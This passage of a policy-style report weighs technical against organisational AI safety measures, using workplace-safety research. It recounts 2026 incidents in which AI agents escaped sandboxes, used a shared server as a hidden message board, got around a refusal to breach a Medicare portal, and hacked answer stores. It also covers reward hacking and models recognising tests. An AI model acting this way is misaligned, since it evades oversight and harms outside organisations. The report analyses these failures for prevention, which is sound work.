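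OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding the coding tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% before the exclusion, which supports the view that its behaviour really improved. However, the correction relies on what the models wrote down, and Astra leaves more unwritten than Sol did. The decline in readable reasoning therefore weakens one safeguard and makes the others harder to measure.

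Models also exploit faults in the tests. In July 2026 the UK institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In November it published a case study of how just one part of an evaluation, the rule for choosing which attacks a monitor faces, can undermine claims that the monitor is reliable. Two laboratories could therefore rate the same monitor differently without either making an obvious mistake.

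In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that single-question tests and counts of refusals can be misleading, according to Business Standard. A model may refuse at first but give way after several follow-up questions. It may also score well by refusing to discuss suicide with someone who needs a sympathetic reply. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which the model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. An unchanged model will usually score lower under that rule, because a longer conversation provides more chances to fail. A company that switches to the better test could therefore report a decline in the same year that its safeguards improved.

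Automating more of the testing would make it cheaper to run enough of these conversations, but the results would depend on how well AI systems mark them. Anthropic warns that such judges can miss harmful content and tend to favour long answers. It also tested a model on judging proposals for safety research, and the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. AI systems may eventually make technical safety work much cheaper, which would raise its return, but at that level of agreement people still have to decide which work is worth doing.

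In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until a model is in use. The report calls the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

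## How far were the AI incidents of 2026 organisational failures?

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems during training or testing, although nobody had told them to. Those who favour organisational work cite the warnings that staff missed, while those who favour technical work cite the barriers that failed. Both kinds of failure occurred, so the incidents are weaker evidence about how to split budgets than either side might hope.

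The best-documented case began in a test at OpenAI. In July its agents took over parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. The second concerns Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the third, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

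| | Hugging Face, July | Anthropic's tests, from April | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Escaped their sandboxes, ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Breached three organisations; one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems | Got around a refusal and read non-public files |
| Technical barrier that was absent or failed | A server that the sandboxes could reach had unknown flaws | The tests had the wrong configuration | The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products, and the portal had a flaw |
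| Decision or check that allowed it | Staff let a test continue after an alarm, and OpenAI later restarted testing after an incomplete repair | No check caught the mistake before the tests ran | OpenAI let an agent without its usual safeguards use the live internet |
| Detection and reporting | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week after it ended, and told the public the next day | Anthropic told the public at least three months after the earliest test | OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September |

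### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The test at OpenAI was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Many tests used the same login for that server.

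In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on this server, at first asking for a missing file. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The responders found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

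A week later the agents' activity disabled the server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they then exploited a flaw that nobody had known about.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when the company made these repairs. The on-call responders had identified it more than a week earlier. This is the clearest organisational failure in the case, because the responders' finding did not reach the leaders who needed it.

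The advice of 27 June is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless, and a decision that was reasonable on the day can look careless afterwards. But besides the alarm itself, the responders knew that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes were communicating, which the sandboxes should have prevented.

The report also contains evidence of technical causes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and the test's developers had warned that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded its main model for cheating. In one exercise, an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied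 the answer and received full credit. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during a training run.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also examined the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. OpenAI's own account puts more emphasis on agents looking for answers online. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that are mainly trying to understand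 the scoring system.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to the Medicare portal. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal was an outdated system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

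OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government's delay was therefore about a tenth of the three months it took the Prime Minister's office to learn of the breach.

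Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people early with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

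The late email was an organisational failure, but it can't have caused a breach that was already over. Faster reporting would have given others less time to exploit the same flaw. Noticing the breach as it happened would have helped more, because it would have given OpenAI another warning three weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records, and it has kept finding more incidents since. By October the company had notified over 100 organisations of incidents in which agents did things their users had not intended, and had confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* adds the US Securities and Exchange Commission and sites belonging to the US commerce department and American universities.

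Such counts depend on how thoroughly a company searches. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better or had fewer chances to misbehave, or the company may have searched less thoroughly. A high count can indicate either danger or good detection, as with the rising number of incident reports on Norwegian railways.

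### Would one better measure have been enough?

One way to test a claim about what caused a breach is to ask whether the breach would still have happened if a single thing had been different. The answers below are judgements, and those for Anthropic rest on the least evidence.

| Case | A technical change that might have been enough | An organisational change that might have been enough |
|---|---|---|
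| Hugging Face | Cutting the tests off from the shared server | Stopping the tests in June until engineers had removed every route out |
| Anthropic's tests | Software that refuses to start a test with an unsafe configuration | A second person who checks each configuration |
| Medicare portal | A monitor that blocks an agent when it tries to get around a refusal | A rule that agents without the usual safeguards may not use the live internet |

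All three cases have entries in both the technical and organisational columns. If an investigator gave each breach a single cause, the choice would reflect the investigator's own judgement more than the facts of the breach.

In the Hugging Face incident, the technical change would more certainly have helped than the organisational one. On 20 July OpenAI blocked this research environment's access to the server, and later removed the server from the environment. If it had done so in June, the agents could not have used that route, whatever the on-call staff decided. But the agents might have found another, since they proved good at finding flaws.

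OpenAI describes other technical measures that would have helped, but these are less certain to have prevented the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If half of the 1,200 agents would otherwise have made such an attempt, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six that did. Any one of them that found a password could post it for all the other agents.

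OpenAI also says that its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This test favours the monitor, because the company improved its detection methods after studying the same incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if it had led to action, and the alarm of 27 June led to none.

The organisational change has a similar weakness. OpenAI did pause its testing for about two days in early July. The pause didn't prevent the breach, because engineers fixed the flaws they knew about but left the route itself in place. A longer pause would have helped only if they had used it to find a better fix. An outside reviewer might have insisted on a better fix, but only if they knew about the message board and understood what it implied.

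Services Australia, the victim in the Medicare case, could also have prevented the breach by repairing or retiring the portal before June, which would have stopped human attackers too. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sound, though awkward coming from the company whose agent broke in. It also shifts part of the cost of AI safety onto organisations that never chose to take part in the test.

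### Why a manager nearly always turns up

An investigator who keeps asking why something failed will usually reach a human decision, because people design, buy and approve every piece of equipment. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in a server that the sandboxes could access. Engineers had allowed that access after weighing convenience against the threat as they understood it then, and they were working to priorities that managers had set.

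An organisational failure can also have a technical cause. Staff let the test continue in June, but OpenAI was still developing tools that would let responders quickly halt a whole class of tests. Better tools might have made stopping the obvious choice. The technical cause will have another human decision behind it, and so on. This chain has no clear end, so investigators tend to stop at something their client can change or someone it can blame.

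An investigation's terms also affect its findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. The published version, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a longer period starting on 26 June, which still excludes the warnings in May. The investigators' task was to understand the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI says it is reviewing its own processes separately. Most public information about OpenAI's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

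METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the web forum LessWrong went further and asked for investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. They could then examine staffing, deadlines and meetings as well as logs, and would probably find more organisational causes.

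The familiar claim that 80% of accidents are due to human error depends heavily on whose errors are counted. Operators started about 8% of the nuclear plant events in the analysis Reason cited. Human performance as a whole, including badly written procedures, accounted for 52% of the root causes. Design and manufacturing faults accounted for another 40%, and because people make those too, the human share could be put at 8%, 52% or 92%.

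Even an agreed figure would not show where to spend money. If a share *s* of accidents has a certain kind of cause, and a measure would prevent a proportion *e* of those accidents, then it prevents

*s* × *e*

of all accidents. Suppose that 80% involve human error and a training course would prevent 5% of those. The course prevents 4% of all accidents. Better equipment that prevents half of the other 20% removes 10% of the total, although it deals with the smaller share. Equipment can also reduce the larger share, as terrain warnings do for pilots' mistakes. If a device caught a quarter of the human errors, it would prevent 20% of all accidents. The 80% figure supplies only *s*. A budget also needs *e* and the price of each measure.

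Accident counts are also biased because they leave out the times when people prevented harm. Suppose that 100 tests would each lead to a breach if nobody stepped in, and that staff stop 95 of them. If investigators found a human mistake in each of the remaining five, they could truthfully report that human error contributed to 100% of breaches, even though staff had prevented 95 others. A company that relied less on its staff because of this report would make itself less safe. OpenAI's responders, for example, traced the July attack to the company's own agents within about a day of an alarm, but nobody knows how many dangerous tests they had stopped earlier.

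### Is culture the root cause?

David Robinson left OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that in three and a half years at the company he helped draft its preparedness framework, the policy it uses to manage the risks of its most capable models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

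Robinson objects to "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argues that a company that waits for problems before fixing them guarantees that it will have some, and that an irreversible loss of control over AI would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. He wants developers to plan slowly and have enough layers of protection to survive a human mistake, as nuclear power plants and busy airports do. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws.

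Other accounts of the Hugging Face breach also stress organisational failures. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

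The best evidence for Robinson's view may be how OpenAI used its existing safeguards. It had long monitored models' written reasoning, but mainly when its staff used them for coding rather than in research tests. Its products had further protections that these tests lacked. The company had a good reason to turn off filters that would have spoiled the measurement, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring what the agents did. OpenAI could therefore have provided much of the missing protection by applying existing safeguards to experimental models, which might be more dangerous than the ones customers use.

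The opposing view is that these were engineering failures, which organisational remedies would not fix. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Training had rewarded the model for cheating, and audits and staff meetings do not change what a model has learned. A more careful company still would not have known about flaws that the maker of the server software had not found. Breaches at Anthropic, under different management, suggest that the problem lies partly in how developers now build and test agents. Robinson could answer that the whole industry shares the same culture, and he also criticises other developers.

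That answer also shows why his claim is difficult to test. If the only evidence of a company's bad culture is that it ignored warnings, then culture can be used to explain every incident afterwards without helping to predict any. A fairer way to test it would be to check whether developers that more often stop a test after an alarm have fewer breaches. No developer has published the figures for this.

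The engineering view is also overstated. OpenAI learned only from reviews after the breach that cheating had become more common during training. An organisation that required someone to check for this during training could have corrected the rewards earlier. Correcting the rewards is a technical task, but the organisation decides whether anyone looks for the problem.

Robinson proposes technical remedies as well as cultural ones. The layers of protection he proposes are largely engineering, and he asks for "new science" to keep powerful systems under control when they act on their own. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his worry that models may recognise alignment tests and behave differently elsewhere, a problem that a better culture alone would not solve. His argument is more convincing as an account of why companies leave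 known safeguards unused than as a reason to spend less on new ones.

### How the companies responded

Replying to Robinson, OpenAI told reporters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In its August report, it plans to strengthen containment, monitor models' reasoning more widely, change training, and set out a clearer process for responding to incidents. The first three measures are mainly technical, but OpenAI wrote the report to cover technical lessons, so the plan doesn't show how much of the problem OpenAI thinks was technical.

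One of OpenAI's new rules would have mattered on 27 June. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The June test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it should stop unless someone can show that it is safe. If many false alarms take longer than 30 minutes to clear up, researchers will lose a lot of work and may press for a higher threshold.

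OpenAI is also building software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, which would turn part of the organisational measure into a technical one. That software would also need testing. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a later incident, cited in Robinson's essay, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

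Kwon promised that OpenAI would immediately notify outside organisations of breaches affecting them and keep them informed. He said the company would support laws requiring such reports. He also said the share of its computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage".

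## Do organisational measures work, and do they level off too?

OpenAI's new rules for alerts and its promise to notify victims quickly are organisational measures with almost no track record. Organisational measures have a longer record in ordinary workplaces, where research has found that some roughly halved accidents and others made no difference. Their effect often depends on whether managers keep giving people time to carry them out.

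### What prevents accidents at work?

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), the large review behind the Sociology Lens article, compared many kinds of safety measure. It covers 100 studies, which evaluated 120 measures. Twenty of the evaluations were randomised trials, 43 compared groups with and without the measure before and after its introduction, and 57 followed injury figures over time. Dyreborg and colleagues rated 50 of the 120 evaluations as low quality.

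The table gives their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference, and a ratio of 0.7 means about 30% fewer injuries when injuries are rare. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Measure and length of follow-up | Randomised trials | Other controlled studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures and other one-way teaching, up to 1 year | – | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
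| Physical training, up to 1 year | – | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |
| Group discussions and counselling, 1–3 years | 0.52 (0.29–0.93) | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |
| Advice from safety consultants, 1–3 years | 1.05 (0.92–1.20) | – |
| Inspection and enforcement, 1–3 years | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Combined measures for individuals and organisations, up to 1 year | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
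| Engineering controls, up to 1 year | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that measures aimed at groups or organisations prevent more accidents than measures aimed at individuals. Engineering controls are most effective, alone or in combination, while regulation and enforcement have smaller effects.

Both sides of the budget argument can cite the review. Measures aimed at organisations worked better than those aimed at individuals, but the strongest results came from engineering controls, which the review counts as organisational. The review also contains little evidence against management systems or safety culture, because it includes only two evaluations of administrative controls, such as safety policies, and none of an attempt to change safety culture.

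The table probably exaggerates the advantage of engineering. The randomised trials of engineering, enforcement and combined measures all found smaller effects than the other controlled studies, so some of the apparent benefit may come from weaker study designs. The results also depend on which injuries are counted. In one hospital study, a better disposal container for needles and blades cut the odds of injuries from the containers by 82%, but the odds of all injuries from sharp objects by only 15%. Researchers usually judge an inspection by all the injuries at a workplace, which makes a large percentage reduction harder to achieve.

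Comparisons within one industry avoid some of these problems. A state programme in West Virginia gave logging companies eight hours of training, site visits and incentives, and had no measurable effect (odds ratio 1.00). Companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had far fewer injuries (0.27). If anything, a trial on hospital wards favoured the organisational measure. Group discussions about needle injuries had a ratio of 0.45, compared with 0.72 for safer needles, but neither result was statistically significant.

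The best evidence for organisational measures may be a study of drivers at Televerket, a Swedish telephone company, which tried four of them:

- a safety campaign, after which accidents rose, though not significantly (1.39);
- nearly eight hours of driver training (0.60);
- three one-hour group discussions, whose suggestions the company had agreed to follow up (0.53);
- a group bonus that shrank with every accident (0.72).

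The discussions took less than half as much time as the training and worked at least as well. Part of the drop in accidents may be due to under-reporting, especially when a report reduced the bonus of the driver's colleagues. Even so, the results differ so much that a manager would learn very little from an average for "organisational measures".

Leadership programmes have mixed results too. When supervisors at an industrial plant changed how they dealt with safety, the odds of minor injuries fell by 75%. In another trial, six of eight measures of workers' attitudes to safety improved at the companies with the programme, but seven improved at the companies without it. *Systematic Review of Workplace Interventions to Support Young Workers’ Safety* cites a study of safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much priority safety receives. Workers who reported more problems with it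 were more likely to report an accident over the next two years. But a dangerous job could cause both the reported problems and the accidents, so this doesn't show that improving the climate would prevent accidents.

Dyreborg and colleagues searched for studies only up to July 2015, and later work has not settled the matter. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) examines 53 reviews published since then. Only three deal mainly with safety culture and attitudes, two with organisation and management, and four with technology and engineering. The underlying studies were often poor, and some measured what workers knew about safety but not whether they had fewer injuries.

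### The hierarchy of controls

Dyreborg and colleagues point out that their results fit the hierarchy of controls, which usually has five levels, ordered from most to least reliable. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Needle injuries in a hospital | An AI agent that might attack outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Give a medicine as a tablet | Cancel the test that requires hacking |
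| Replace it with something safer | Use a drip system without needles | Use a less capable model |
| Engineering control | Use needles that cover themselves | Run the agent in a sandbox with no route to the internet |
| Administrative control | Forbid staff to put caps back on needles | Require a second person to check each test |
| Protective equipment | Wear gloves | Strengthen the defences of possible victims |

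The higher levels depend less on people making the right decision every time. If a safeguard prevents a proportion *e* of accidents when people use it, and they use it in a proportion *u* of dangerous situations, it prevents

*u* × *e*

of all accidents. A device with *e* = 80% that staff use half the time prevents 40%. Perfecting the device would raise this to 50%, but getting staff to use it every time would raise it to 80%.

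Hospitals that introduced safer needles show the difference *u* can make. In two studies, hospitals trained staff and then removed the old needles, and injury rates fell by 80% and 51%. A Texas hospital left the old devices available, and its rate fell by only 22%. The safer needles were a technical measure, but removing the old ones was a management decision that probably accounted for much of the needles' success.

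Across the controlled studies, engineering that works without a decision by the worker had an odds ratio of 0.31. Studies that tracked injuries over time are less clear. In those, the ratio was 0.58 for this kind of engineering and 0.55 for equipment that staff must choose to use. The 0.55 estimate is very uncertain, so the two effects could still differ considerably.

The hierarchy also has exceptions. At a Norwegian metalworking company, managers made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and remained low ten years later. This is a simple before-and-after comparison at one company, but few engineering controls in the review did as well. Strict enforcement apparently brought *u* close to 1, though dismissing people for their mistakes could discourage reporting in other settings.

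### Rules on paper and rules in use

Organisations can adopt a safeguard without using it. Two American hospitals introduced equipment for lifting patients and a policy of lifting as little as possible by hand. Recorded injuries fell by 44% at one hospital and did not change at the other. Few staff used the equipment, and each department now had to pay for its injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues therefore suspect that the 44% fall reflects less reporting by employees rather than fewer injuries.

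Laws have the same weakness. A US rule requires factories to cut off a machine's power before anyone repairs it. After adjusting for other trends, researchers found no fall in deaths attributable to the rule, and suggested that many employers were not complying. A law can also require something that doesn't work, as when compulsory training for surface miners produced no consistent reduction in injuries. The clearest success was a law that made hospitals adopt safer needles, after which needle injuries fell by about 32%. That law worked by spreading an engineering control, so the gain was partly technical and partly organisational.

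Inspections are easier to test because a regulator can choose workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied random inspections in California, for which Dyreborg and colleagues report a short-term odds ratio of 0.86 (0.77–0.95). The effect was not significant in the medium term. A randomised trial in Ontario found no significant benefit from enforcement (0.99) or from offering companies advice instead (1.05).

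The confidence intervals of the two results overlap, and inspections that cut the odds of injury by 5–10% would be consistent with both. The results may also differ because the regulators acted differently. In American studies, inspections that led to penalties tended to work better than advice or inspections without penalties. How long the benefit lasts is unclear, partly because Dyreborg and colleagues give a long-term odds ratio of 0.77 in their text but 0.96 in their summary table.

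Even a small effect can be worthwhile if it reaches many workplaces. Suppose an industry has 100,000 injuries a year, of which one machine causes 5,000. Inspections that prevent 5% of all injuries would prevent 5,000, while a guard that prevents 70% of the machine's injuries would prevent 3,500. This argument for regulation is stronger for an industry with thousands of employers than for AI, which has a handful of leading developers.

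There is less evidence for voluntary audits than for inspections. *Occupational safety interventions directed at the group or organisational level*, the Campbell Collaboration's plain-language summary of the review, lists audits and certification among the measures with insufficient or limited evidence. Audited airlines have a safer record, but they also differ from other airlines in other ways, so the audits may not be the reason.

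### How organisational measures weaken

Safety routines take time, so people under pressure to finish other work are tempted to skip them. When nothing goes wrong, skipping them seems harmless. *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) uses a computer simulation to examine how skipping routines can gradually become common without anyone deciding to lower standards.

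Lyneis and Madnick simulated an organisation with a stream of tasks and a limited staff. The number of incidents depends on how good its safety rules are and how closely people follow them. People follow the rules more closely when they feel in danger or managers insist, and less closely when work piles up. Over about six months, the organisation also adjusts its staffing to the time tasks actually take. The researchers then added pressures and remedies step by step.

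| Workload | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rises permanently by 5% | Workers react only to personal danger | Incidents settle at a higher level |
| Rises permanently by 5% | Managers also react when incidents increase | Incidents return almost to their old level, and staffing grows |
| Fluctuates around the same average | Managers react when incidents increase | People gradually stop following the rules, and incidents rise |
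| Fluctuates | The organisation always staffs for full compliance | Incidents fall and stay steady, but output per person falls too |
| Fluctuates | The organisation learns from incidents but gives safety low priority | The rules improve, but people follow them less, and much of the gain disappears within three years |
| Fluctuates | The organisation learns and gives safety high priority | Incidents fall furthest |

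Surprisingly, fluctuations in workload do more damage than a permanent increase, even though they leave the average workload unchanged. When the increase is permanent, managers can clearly see that they need more staff. Fluctuations cause a series of small lapses, each of which the organisation comes to regard as normal.

Suppose a team handles 100 tasks a month, each with eight hours of work and two hours of safety checks, so it needs 1,000 staff hours. One month it receives 105 tasks and shortens the checks to fit them into the same hours. The average task that month takes about 9.52 hours. If managers use that figure to plan the next normal month, they will provide about 952 hours. The work still takes 800, which leaves 152 for checks that need 200, a cut of about a quarter even though the workload is back to normal.

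Learning doesn't prevent this erosion in the simulation. Better rules reduce incidents, and when there are fewer incidents, managers insist less on people following the rules. Learning also has diminishing returns, as software testing does, because an organisation has less to learn from as incidents become rarer.

The simulation shows how safety can erode, but not how often it does. Lyneis and Madnick assumed that pressure makes people cut corners, and the results partly follow from that assumption. They do cite a study of a call centre where the time spent on each call gradually fell, and standards and staffing then fell too. Dyreborg and colleagues describe a hospital programme to prevent injuries from moving patients. Back injuries declined while the programme was being introduced, but declined less afterwards, as funding and interest faded.

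Adding procedures may not help when staff are short of time. If they have two hours for checks and each check takes 15 minutes, they can do eight. A ninth would displace one of the others or make all of them more hurried, so adding it may reduce safety. Lyneis and Madnick cite research suggesting that rules improve safety only up to a point, after which the added complexity outweighs the benefit. Much like layers of technical safeguards, organisational measures can therefore level off because each addition interferes with the others.

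Technical measures also need upkeep. Dyreborg and colleagues found only limited evidence that engineering controls had a small effect after three years or more. But injuries at three care homes kept falling for four years after the homes installed ceiling lifts.

### High reliability or normal accidents?

Some organisations seem to resist this decay for decades. Researchers of high-reliability organisations studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams to find out how. They found four common features: agreement that safety and performance both come first, a culture that lets junior staff act within a clear chain of command, constant learning, and extensive redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

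Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In his theory of normal accidents, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that society should not build systems with both properties where an accident would be catastrophic. Adding safeguards makes them more complex, which can cause further accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for safety in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown.

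Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both theories. They argue that the high-reliability researchers studied fairly simple, loosely coupled systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. In peacetime a carrier can delay flights in bad weather, so safety rarely conflicts with its other goals. Staff also understand almost all the technical aspects of their work. NASA, by contrast, let the space shuttle fly with more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time for potential problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

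Dulac and colleagues disagree with Perrow, arguing that redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or separate its parts, all of which reduce the complexity that worried Perrow. They want engineers and managers to analyse the equipment and the organisation together, because accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, they produced a false signal that it had landed. The software shut off the engines, as it was designed to do on landing, and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson developed the method they recommend, and the article offers more argument than evidence that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

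Their criticism matters for AI because a leading developer probably has more in common with the shuttle programme than with a peacetime aircraft carrier. Nobody fully understands how its models work, and it has commercial reasons to keep to a schedule. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also interacted in ways nobody had planned. When OpenAI later removed the server the agents shared, it reduced the system's complexity, as Dulac and colleagues recommend.

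One feature of aircraft carriers may still be worth copying. Junior sailors can stop a landing, but they can't order a risky one to continue. An AI company could similarly let any employee pause a test but require senior approval to resume it. If pausing was itself safe, an employee who paused a test unnecessarily would only delay it.

### Can people supervise AI agents?

Among organisational measures for AI, human approval of an agent's actions has the most detailed data. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the requests from its coding agent.

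That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's performance stayed the same.

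This is a rare direct measurement of diminishing returns from human review. After 50 requests, testers were less than a third as likely to stop a dangerous command as they were at the start. If the testers and the classifier missed commands independently, having a tired person check every command as well would add little, reducing the share of dangerous commands let through from 11% with the classifier alone to 9.5%.

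Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it developed the classifier, sells the product, and reports that customers who use the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. Hyrax's figures also don't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and the 89% may not hold against someone trying to defeat it.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one by one allowed 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task, and stopped the other 60% or so. Each person saw only seven such actions, which may have kept them more attentive. The tasks also differed from Anthropic's, so we can't tell from the gap how much fatigue mattered.

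The same experiment tested rules that users wrote in advance. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval at the time of the action (95% confidence interval 10–40 points). Only 16 of those participants wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that people find it hard to foresee everything an agent might do, which is a problem for any company that relies mainly on written rules.

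The problem also appears in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval without a check, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run an installation script may look routine even when the script contains commands that the user never sees. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often review prevented a problem.

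Better design could make people's attention more useful. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may need more revision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they supervise agents depends on the risk, their trust in the tool and the time available. It recommends making an action's consequences clearer, including whether the action can be undone.

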